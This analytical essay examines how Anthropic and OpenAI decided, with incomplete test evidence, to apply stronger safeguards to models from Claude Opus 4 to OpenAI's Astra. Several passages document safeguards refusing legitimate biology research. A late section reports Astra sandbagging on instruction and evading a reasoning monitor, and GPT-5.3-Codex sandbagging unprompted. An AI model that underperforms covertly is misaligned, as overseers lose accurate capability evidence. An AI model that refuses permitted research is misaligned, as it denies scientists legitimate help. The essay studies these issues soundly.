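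Anthropic said that the scores increased its concern, but it did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. This caution was reasonable because the threshold concerns what a novice can do with the model's help, and a model may complete a task on a computer that a novice could not carry out in a laboratory. The 0.83 was also the best of five attempts, and a novice might not know which answer to trust. Anthropic made this argument about a separate set of biology questions, on which Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but reached 0.81 when graders counted its best answer out of 30. It preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were correct.

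The knowledge questions gave less reason for concern. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions, and experts graded the models' answers against those of people with doctorates in the field. Opus 4 did better than the doctorate holders on 17 questions, well below the threshold of 27 and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic put little weight on this result because human grading made the scores unreliable. The two system cards even give different scores for Sonnet 3.7, with 17 in its own card and 18 in the later one.

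Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, called the thresholds for both the knowledge questions and the uplift trial "absurd". The criticism is reasonable for at least the knowledge questions. A model that outperforms specialists on half the questions might already greatly help someone with only basic training, so a score below 27 is weak evidence of safety.

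SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote the virology questions to test how well people or models solve problems in laboratory work. Experts averaged 22.1%, and Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that, so Anthropic called the test saturated. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, had scored only 43.8%. The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. With the threshold at expert level, the test could no longer rule out dangerous capability in any recent model, but it still had plenty of room to measure improvement between models.

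Anthropic was less consistent about the laboratory biology questions, which come from a public benchmark called LAB-Bench. In the Sonnet 3.7 card, it said it no longer considered them a valid rule-out test. It used them again for Opus 4 and, as Stein-Perlman noted, did not mention its earlier view. Opus 4 reached human level on three of the four parts and fell well short on the fourth, which involved reading scientific figures.

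Finally, Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days probing the models. They reported that Opus 4 posed substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. These are judgements rather than measurements, but the experts could follow up on suspicious answers, which a fixed set of questions does not allow.

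Together, the results justify doubt about Opus 4. The planning trial result was close to the threshold, one virology score was above it, and the experts noticed a change. The main evidence against that doubt came from the knowledge questions, which Anthropic itself did not trust much.

### Clearing Sonnet 4 and ruling out ASL-4

Anthropic was less demanding with Sonnet 4. The model scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks, both above the level that would have ruled out ASL-3. Anthropic wrote that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true, but scores between the two thresholds were supposed to prompt further evaluation.

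Anthropic had accepted such a score before. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 69.7% on an earlier version of the virology evaluation, and Anthropic had concluded that this score alone could neither rule ASL-3 in nor rule it out, so it relied on the model's other results to keep it at ASL-2. For Sonnet 4, the other evidence was the planning trial and Deloitte's opinion that the model was similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4.

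Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic did not explain which tests determined its decision. He added that Sonnet 4 is not necessarily safe just because it is weaker than Opus 4. This is logically correct, because both models could be over the threshold. The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is more useful because Anthropic had already cleared that model, but it is only as reliable as that clearance. Anthropic planned to test Sonnet 4 further and did not expect the results to change the outcome.

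The planning trial may still justify ASL-2 if the narrower interval is right and the released model was not much stronger than the version in the trial. But Anthropic did not give Sonnet 4's middling virology scores the weight that its rule for doubtful cases seems to require. If it had, it would have had to explain the scores in more detail or put both models under ASL-3.

Anthropic also had to establish that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It relied on three kinds of evidence:

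- On difficult biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, against 0.41 ± 0.1 for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic called this weak evidence, because comparing each model only with the last one can hide a gradual climb past a threshold.
- On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models were clearly below the rule-out line. On the other two, a substantial share of the answers were above the lower line, and Anthropic found that models could sometimes score well by looking up known results.
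- An outside expert spent two days with the model and thought it unlikely to help specialists to a substantially concerning degree.

None of this evidence is very strong alone. But the ASL-4 threshold is much higher than the ASL-3 threshold, and Opus 4 had improved clearly on its predecessor in the ASL-3 tests but barely in the ASL-4 tests.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published more about its testing than its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, credits only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Epoch AI agreed that only Anthropic claimed to have run one on a current model, though OpenAI had run one on the older GPT-4. Epoch AI also counted ten biological risk evaluations for Opus 4, against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It found no specific thresholds for danger on individual tests in the reports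 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic did publish such thresholds, which is partly why critics could find fault with them.

Readers still could not reconstruct the decision. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on Opus 4, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a checklist for good reporting, but did not assess uplift trials. Even for the best-reported of its tests, Anthropic met or partly met only 11 of 23 criteria. It gave no labelled confidence intervals for the virology questions. It also gave no sample question from the private knowledge test, so readers could not tell whether that test required simple recall or planning.

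Reed and colleagues also found that none of the three developers said what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. This is the most serious omission in the Opus 4 case. Anthropic published a cutoff for each test but did not say how it would combine a pass on one with a fail on another. It could have reached either decision from the same results, and no outsider could have shown that it had misapplied its method. A company can describe how it weighs its tests without revealing their contents, so the need to keep dangerous biology secret does not explain the omission.

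Epoch AI still thought the precaution was largely justified because the danger remained plausible. The tests had not answered the main sceptical arguments, that weapons work needs hands-on skill and well-equipped laboratories. But Epoch AI thought sceptics might overstate the importance of hands-on skill, and noted that many people already have access to laboratories.

Anthropic had a little evidence of its own on hands-on skill from a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work. It saw no benefit from Claude, but reported that even the participants without the model did surprisingly well. The pilot was too small, and its tasks too easy, to show whether Claude helped, and larger laboratory trials came only after the decision.

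If weak tests and a plausible danger are enough to justify the safeguards on Opus 4, as Epoch AI argued, they also justify precaution for other models with similar abilities. Epoch AI described OpenAI's o4-mini as broadly as capable as Opus 4, yet OpenAI had released it without treating it as High capability in biology. A developer that accepts Epoch AI's argument needs a further reason to exempt a model. Anthropic's best reason for exempting Sonnet 4 was its lower score in the planning trial.

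### A decision that came before the results

Anthropic had decided on the stronger safeguards after launching Sonnet 3.7, before it had these results. By then it had seen Sonnet 3.7 improve on several biology tests, and in that model's card it had put a "substantial probability" on its next model needing ASL-3.

The system card for Opus 4 gives a different impression. In it, Anthropic wrote that its failure to rule out ASL-3 capabilities "led to our precautionary decision". The two accounts are compatible if the company first decided to have the safeguards ready and switched on, and later made the formal finding its policy required. In that case, the tests had less influence than the card implies. Anthropic would still have planned to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3 if it had scored no higher than Sonnet 4. The results mattered more for confirming that ASL-3 was enough and for deciding whether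 Sonnet 4 needed it too.

Because Anthropic decided early, it had already paid to build the new screening and security systems by launch, and it could not recover that money by leaving them off. In the formula *p* × *e* × *H* > *C*, *C* then included only the burdens still to come, mainly the extra computation and the legitimate questions that the safeguards would block, so a lower probability of danger was enough to justify switching them on. Early preparation also protected the launch. "We really don't want to impact customers," Jared Kaplan told Perrigo earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finishing the safeguards.

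The drawback is that a company gains less from careful testing once it has decided to apply safeguards. Anthropic did not prioritize showing that Opus 4 could do without them, and it had little reason to pay for a trial with hundreds of participants when it was going to apply them anyway. Saving that money is sensible for a single model. If a company did the same with every new model, its safeguards would depend more on its release schedule than on its evidence.

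The early decision also limits what the case shows about commercial pressure. Because the safeguards were ready when Opus 4 launched, Anthropic never had to hold back a finished model while it built protections that tests had unexpectedly shown to be necessary. That would have been a much harder test of its policy than the Opus 4 launch.

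## Deciding on less explicit grounds: OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI's framework did not require the company to show that a model was safely below a threshold, so outsiders have to infer its reasons from what it published at each launch. At first, OpenAI gave little explanation for its biology decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as over the threshold on test scores much like those of o3, a model it had cleared in April. Its later cybersecurity decisions followed a clearer rule.

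### From the June notice to the July launch

OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its Safety Advisory Group had found o3 and the smaller o4-mini below the High threshold in all three areas the company tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These were the first models OpenAI released under version 2 of the framework. It therefore applied the same rule to o3 in April and to ChatGPT agent in July, so any difference in outcome came from the evidence or from the people judging it.

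In its June notice, OpenAI conceded that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. It also said it was unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High.

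OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 29 days after the notice. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the model as a small improvement on predecessors that were "already on the cusp" of High. It argues that recent gains each looked minor alone, but enough of them could push a model over the threshold.

### What the tests of ChatGPT agent found

OpenAI compared the agent with its earlier models and with human experts.

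| Test | What it covers | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Information on five stages of making a weapon | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing was also above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions on laboratory problems | No higher than earlier models | All models, even the older GPT-4o, beat the experts' average of 40% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 open questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Highest of the models | All models were below the median expert's 42% |
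| Tacit knowledge | Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Above 63%, but not above 80% | All the other models were in the same range |
| Novel weapon design | Probing by specialists from Signature Science, a national security contractor | No result at the Critical level | No significant help beyond existing resources |

ProtocolQA is the only one of these tests on which OpenAI reported the agent ahead of every earlier model, but that lead depends on a revised score for o3. OpenAI gave o3 a score of 43% in April, then lowered it in July after further work to remove cases in which the model could have found the answers online. The correction was sensible, but o3's score when OpenAI cleared it was higher than the agent's score when OpenAI designated it.

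OpenAI reported expert scores alongside the models' results but did not state which score would indicate danger. It later published such cutoffs for these tests. ChatGPT agent would have fallen below both of the cutoffs OpenAI used in 2026: 54% on ProtocolQA and 80% on tacit knowledge.

The outside testers saw more of a change. Eight people from SecureBio manually tested the agent on questions that o3 usually failed. The agent also failed the 15 hard virology questions, but it correctly answered four of the ten questions that required an extensive search of the scientific literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. If the agent had only o3's 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would have got four or more right only about 5% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, though ten questions is a small sample and SecureBio picked them because they depend on searching.

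Some of SecureBio's other results probably understate the agent's abilities. During tests on pathogens and molecular biology, the agent began to answer after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds instead of its usual long series of searches, and it scored below o3. Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours probing the agent and found that it was better than earlier models at locating obscure publications and could handle several linked requests at once.

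OpenAI also invited seven biosecurity experts to use a version without safety training for three to five hours each. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, though it did worse when it had to operate software. They expected it to help graduate students most, along with researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills, and the model's errors could delay even a semi-experienced person by months. The High threshold concerns novices, so the experts' strongest evidence was about people more skilled than those the threshold covers.

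### Why this model and not o3

The agent's tools are part of the explanation. It could browse, run code and combine many sources, and SecureBio found that it did better than o3 mainly on tasks where these abilities helped. OpenAI's own tests support this explanation less, because o3 with browsing did about as well on the long-form questions, and the experts found the agent less reliable when it had to use tools.

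OpenAI relied on the accumulation of small gains. This is a reasonable way to guard against the risk of a gradual rise in capability. Anthropic also recognised that risk when it compared each model only with the last. But if o3 was already close to the threshold and the agent was only slightly better, the doubt about the agent applied almost equally to o3. A company that follows this reasoning should re-examine whether the previous model had already crossed the threshold. OpenAI did not publish such a review, and its July card still listed o4-mini as "not a High capability model in biology".

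Another possibility is that the safeguards had become ready. OpenAI disclosed in June that it was already running early versions on o3 and other models, and that it had used the experience to improve its monitoring and human review. A designation would therefore have cost the company less in July than in April. In the earlier invented example, if only $10 million of the $50 million remains to be spent, the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.2%. A model with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous would then move from ordinary to stronger safeguards without any change in its ability.

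OpenAI did not cite readiness as a reason for designating ChatGPT agent, but it did for GPT-5 a month later. It again lacked definitive evidence, described the model as still "on the cusp", and said it was treating GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

GPT-5 also helps to separate the explanations, because SecureBio tested its reasoning version and o3 on the same questions.

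| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 | xAI's Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | Not given | 22.6% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | 45.8% | Not given |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 37.4% | Not given |

GPT-5 scored lower than o3 on three of the five tests, and SecureBio's manual probing found the two broadly similar. Better searching may explain ChatGPT agent's designation, but neither tools nor a measured gain in biological skill explains GPT-5's. OpenAI had become more willing to act on the same degree of doubt.

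That was probably an improvement. All these models did far better than most of the experts SecureBio tested, and nobody had shown that o3 was safe. OpenAI didn't break its own rules by clearing o3, but Anthropic's May 2025 rule would have required an affirmative case that the model was far enough below the threshold, which would have been hard to make given these scores.

### A working rule for cybersecurity

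OpenAI routinely treated later models in the GPT-5 series as High in biology, but waited longer to do so in cybersecurity. It placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025, below High. The next month, in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High and predicted that models would soon cross the threshold.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that now limits large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills, so it chose a test for each:

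- Professional "capture the flag" contests, in which a model breaks into prepared systems, test whether it can find and exploit flaws.
- CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, tests whether it can do so consistently.
- Cyber Range, OpenAI's set of simulated networks, tests whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish.

OpenAI regarded strong results on all three tests as necessary for High but not sufficient, because the tests lack the defenders and clutter of a real network. The tests can therefore only rule High out. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership judged that GPT-5.2-Codex did not perform consistently enough to reach High.

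GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it could not be certain the model had High capability but "cannot rule out the possibility", and it applied the safeguards. OpenAI's framework has no default for doubtful cases, but the company acted here as if it did. It explained which results had cleared earlier models, why the new results did not clear this one, and what followed from that.

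GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor on the contests and scored slightly higher on CVE-Bench, 90% against 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance. The model clearly improved only on Cyber Range, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. One success in 16 tries counted as solving a scenario, so this result measures the model's best performance more than its reliability.

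Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also found mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but its success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was slightly lower, at 72% compared with 75%. It solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios, which require planning an attack in several stages. These results fit a precautionary designation better than a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

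Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the precautionary classification of GPT-5.3-Codex as fact. Fortune (2026) quotes his post calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", alongside the company's statement that it had no definitive evidence the model could fully automate attacks. A headline about ChatGPT agent had earlier presented precaution as fact in the same way.

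In March, OpenAI extended the cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time. The introduction to its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says the approach builds on the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, but does not say whether OpenAI now had proof of High capability.

### Astra: proof in one field, precaution in the other

The next doubt concerned the Critical level, which a model reaches in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had also delayed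 parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

By then OpenAI had direct evidence, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break into it. Experts supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 it had adapted the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found new flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain greater control of the machine within 12 hours.

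These are rule-in evaluations, since the task is close to what the threshold describes. But the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI reported success against one browser and one operating system. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, which used real software and hardware. The preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. However, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra "meets" the threshold is well supported, but it involved judgement about how far two successes generalise.

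More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating Astra as High in biology "precautionarily". By then it had published an indicative threshold for each of its four tests, based on how well experts do. It also reported a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that safety training cannot make a model look less capable than it is.

| Biology test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
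|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the one on tacit knowledge only because refusals were counted as correct. That is the cautious choice, and it gives an upper limit on what the model knows. OpenAI was also considering retiring two of the tests that Astra passed, because models may now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. On ProtocolQA, Astra did about as well as o3 had in OpenAI's original figure of April 2025. The tests could no longer rule out that a new model was dangerous, and they were not designed to establish that it was. OpenAI said that laboratory trials with novices might eventually change its conclusion.

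OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra's cybersecurity capability in 25 days because it could have Astra attack real software in a closed environment and report the flaws to the software's makers afterwards. Biology allows no such direct test, so doubt about a model's biological capability may last as long as developers have only partial tests.

A newer problem is that models may fail tests deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had already seen GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperform on questions about subjects such as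 biology without being told to. These findings weaken any decision that relies on low scores, including OpenAI's conclusions that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement.

The table sets these decisions beside Anthropic's.

| Developer | Model | Date | Stated ground | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High in all areas | No designation |
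| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Precaution: could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Below the ASL-3 threshold | Kept at ASL-2 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Precaution: small gains on models close to High | High safeguards in biology |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Precaution: mainly readiness for later updates | High safeguards in biology |
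| OpenAI | GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Not consistent enough for High in cybersecurity | High safeguards in biology only |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Precaution: passed all three cybersecurity tests | High safeguards extended to cybersecurity |
| OpenAI | Astra, cybersecurity | August 2026 | Precaution: could not rule out Critical | Stricter security, some internal work paused |
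| OpenAI | Astra, cybersecurity | September 2026 | Evidence: working attacks on hardened software | Critical safeguards, limited access to advanced abilities |
| OpenAI | Astra, biology | September 2026 | Precaution: passed three of four tests | High safeguards kept |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outsiders can tell that a result is inconclusive only if the developer has said what would count as conclusive. In the 2025 reports that Epoch AI reviewed, neither Google DeepMind nor Meta gave a biology score that would have triggered a designation. Reed and colleagues did not cover Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, and neither their study nor Epoch AI's review shows how these companies have handled doubtful cases since.

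Google DeepMind's framework includes early-warning levels, set below the capability that worries the company. A model that reaches one may be getting close to that capability, and the warning gives the company time to prepare. This resembles the buffer in Anthropic's first policy more than it resembles a precautionary designation. The difference matters most when a model triggers the warning just before launch. A precautionary designation requires the stronger safeguards to be in place at release, while an early warning alone does not determine how much protection the model needs in the meantime.

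xAI's reliance on numerical benchmark scores leaves little room for a doubtful result. The doubt then moves to whether the benchmark measures the danger at all. SecureBio's results for Grok 4 show how much depends on the rule a company chooses. Grok 4 was close to GPT-5 on the text-only virology questions, ahead of it in molecular biology and behind it on the other two tests they shared. OpenAI considered similar scores uncertain enough to treat GPT-5 as High, yet it had cleared o3 with scores in the same range four months earlier.

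## Applying the safeguards and counting their cost

Anthropic's ASL-3 includes a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model weights. OpenAI's safeguards for High capability cover the same two dangers. Screening takes far less computing power than it did in 2025, but it still blocks many legitimate queries from biologists.

### Screening users at Anthropic

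The deployment standard requires Anthropic to make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous capability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. The company therefore worked mainly against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that reliably get a model to answer dangerous questions across a whole subject. It did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

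Its main defence is the classifier guards, which are separate language models. They read the user's messages and the model's answers as they appear, and block a narrow range of dangerous content. To build them, Anthropic described prohibited uses, uses that may be legitimate but are close to dangerous ones, and clearly harmless uses. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the guards to tell the three kinds apart.

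Anthropic added other measures around the guards:

- Slower, more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards. This offline monitoring cannot stop an answer, but it shows how often the guards fail and how often they block harmless questions.
- A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. The top reward comes to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needs 50 hours.
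- Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials.
- When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it generates many similar examples and retrains the guards on them, which it can often do within ten days.
- Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions from some of the blocking. Anthropic checks that they are genuine, have basic security and have followed its rules in the past, and it keeps monitoring them.

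### Protecting the weights

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for the security standard. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Work computers run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code need extra review.

Most of these are common practice at security-conscious companies. The limits on outbound data are less common, and they work because model weights are very large files. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. A thief sending out 100 megabytes a second could copy them in less than three hours. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take almost 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in May 2025 and expected to tighten them.

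The standard covers criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately. It does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups that Anthropic considers comparably capable.

### OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI first trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical instructions on "dual-use" biology, which can be used for medicine or for an attack. On the hardest prompts from testers with relevant doctorates, the model gave a safe answer 88% of the time, compared with 78% for o4-mini.

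Two monitors run on all of the agent's traffic to cover the remaining cases. A fast classifier picks out content about biology and passes it to a reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to make a weapon. Automated systems and human reviewers can ban the account, and in extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police. Anthropic emphasizes bans less in its published ASL-3 measures.

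OpenAI also had a bug bounty, and it protected the model's weights with access controls, limits on outbound data and monitoring. Its exemptions were less advanced, because at launch it was still building a programme that would give vetted researchers detailed answers to dual-use questions but still block help with weapons.

### Computing and staff

Every safeguard that reads a conversation uses computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an early research version of Anthropic's safeguards added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it said only that the extra computing power its safeguards needed was "moderate".

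The compute needed to run the classifiers has since fallen a long way. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four versions of the system. They first replaced the previous generation with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question. This was harder to get past but used 50% more compute. They then added a lighter classifier to screen conversations first and pass only suspicious ones to the heavier classifier. This cut compute to 28% of what the previous generation used.

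The last version uses a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing to run and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, which cut the safeguard's cost to 3.5% of the previous generation's. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the research version did, the last version adds less than 1%.

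Staff time is harder to count, because neither company gave its cost in its launch reports. Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees in security and related work in May 2025, just within the 5% to 10% its policy called for, though it would have needed many of them even without ASL-3. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, which gives some idea of the effort behind the classifiers alone. Part of this work has other uses. For example, Anthropic found that to limit outbound data it had to learn how data left its systems, which improved its ability to detect intrusions in general.

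### Legitimate research that gets blocked

The published figures for blocked queries range from a twentieth of a percent to almost three quarters, largely because they count different things.

| Date | What the researchers or company counted | Share blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Additional refusals in 5,000 ordinary conversations, research version of Anthropic's guards | 0.38% |
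| May 2025 | Graduate-level biology questions, before and after Anthropic retrained its guards against new jailbreaks | 17.9%, then 21.5% |
| December 2025 | All queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, newest version of the guards | 0.05% |
| June 2026 | Sessions with Claude Fable 5 in which any safeguard triggered | Under 5% |
| July 2026 | Legitimate biology tasks, 16 combinations of model and agent software | 7% to 74% |

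Cunningham and colleagues ran the new guards on a month of real traffic and found a blocking rate of 0.05% across all users, down from 0.073% for the previous generation of production guards. This drop is smaller than the comparison with the research version suggests.

Such averages are a poor measure of how the guards affect biologists, because most people never ask Claude about biology. If one query in 100 concerned biology and all the blocked queries were among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the guards blocked 5% of biology queries. Protection and access can also conflict. According to the May 2025 figures, retraining cut the success rate of jailbreaks in Anthropic's test from 11% to 0.53%, but the guards then blocked more ordinary academic biology. Anthropic thought it could probably correct this by training the guards on more harmless examples.

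The problem remained a year later, when Anthropic released the much more capable Claude Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. In August, it conceded that it had expected many false positives among biologists and had accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. It had reduced the effect by sending blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Fortune (2026) quotes a company spokesperson warning that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers, although that statement came in a dispute about a separate restriction on AI research.

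Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, reported the widest range in the table. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and wrote 46 fictional ones that look like real research but conceal a hazard. Refusal rates on the hazardous tasks ran from 1% to 62%, so even the strictest combination accepted more than a third of them. The hazards were deliberately hard to spot, and the refusals may come from a model's training as well as from separate guards. Still, refusals can deny biologists a lot of legitimate help without reliably protecting the public.

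LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which introduces the same benchmark, quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle on his work with frontier AI in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." Boyle helped create the benchmark, so he is not neutral, but Anthropic's own account of Fable 5 supports him. In 2025, OpenAI's testers similarly flagged 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology. In a deliberately difficult test, about 35% of what ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor flagged was harmless.

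The safeguards now use less of Anthropic's computing power, so most of the remaining burden may fall on researchers. This makes it easier for the company to keep a precautionary designation in place, but it also gives the company less reason to find out whether the model needs one, unless enough biologists complain or leave.

### How Anthropic narrowed its commitments before the launch

A company can also reduce the burden of a designation by promising less. Anthropic changed its policy twice in the two months before it released Opus 4.

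In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would warn of the next level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1*, which took effect on 31 March 2025, dropped the promise to define those tests in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day Opus 4 came out, accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that changes needed the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic later added that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered the warning tests.

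"Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic stated in the policy's changelog that it would no longer keep the commitment, and it linked a marked-up copy of the changes on its website. But the website's summary referred to "minor updates" and mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic's reason was that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels, which is true. Its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, for example, required ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 deployment standard. But it could have kept the promise for each threshold separately, by publishing tests for state-level weapons work before it released a model under ASL-3. Fixing the tests in advance would have stopped it from choosing a standard after seeing a model's results. Anthropic did test Opus 4 for ASL-4 capability, so the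 change did little to weaken that model's protection. It weakened preparation for later models more, since the safeguards for ASL-4 were also still undefined.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. Its security standard no longer covered "sophisticated insiders" or any insider compromised by a state. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new term is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. It means anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer who decides to copy the weights would count.

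Anthropic argued that the danger from CBRN-3 models comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, it was more worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from within than about theft.

This reasoning supports putting jailbreaks first, but it does not show that insider theft is a small risk. One employee who published the weights could permanently give everyone an unguarded model. The company gave up its duty to show that its defences against such employees were good enough, but it kept the defences, including the rule that a second person must approve access, and promised further improvements.

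The timing makes the change look worse, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard a week before it had to meet it. If it could not meet the standard, its policy called for interim measures that gave the same assurance or, as a last resort, for deleting the weights. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until it met the standard. Failing to meet it might therefore have been very expensive. Anthropic has not said whether it would have met the earlier version, and the date alone does not prove that it would have failed. But a company that narrows a standard so close to the deadline should explain what it could not have shown under the old wording. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". Of the two changes, this one is harder to defend, because it directly reduced what the designation of Opus 4 required.

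### What to check

Safeguards can be narrower than the risk category they are meant to address. CBRN-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's classifier guards initially covered only biological ones. OpenAI's designation of ChatGPT agent covers both biology and chemistry, but the first of the agent's two monitors selects content about biology.

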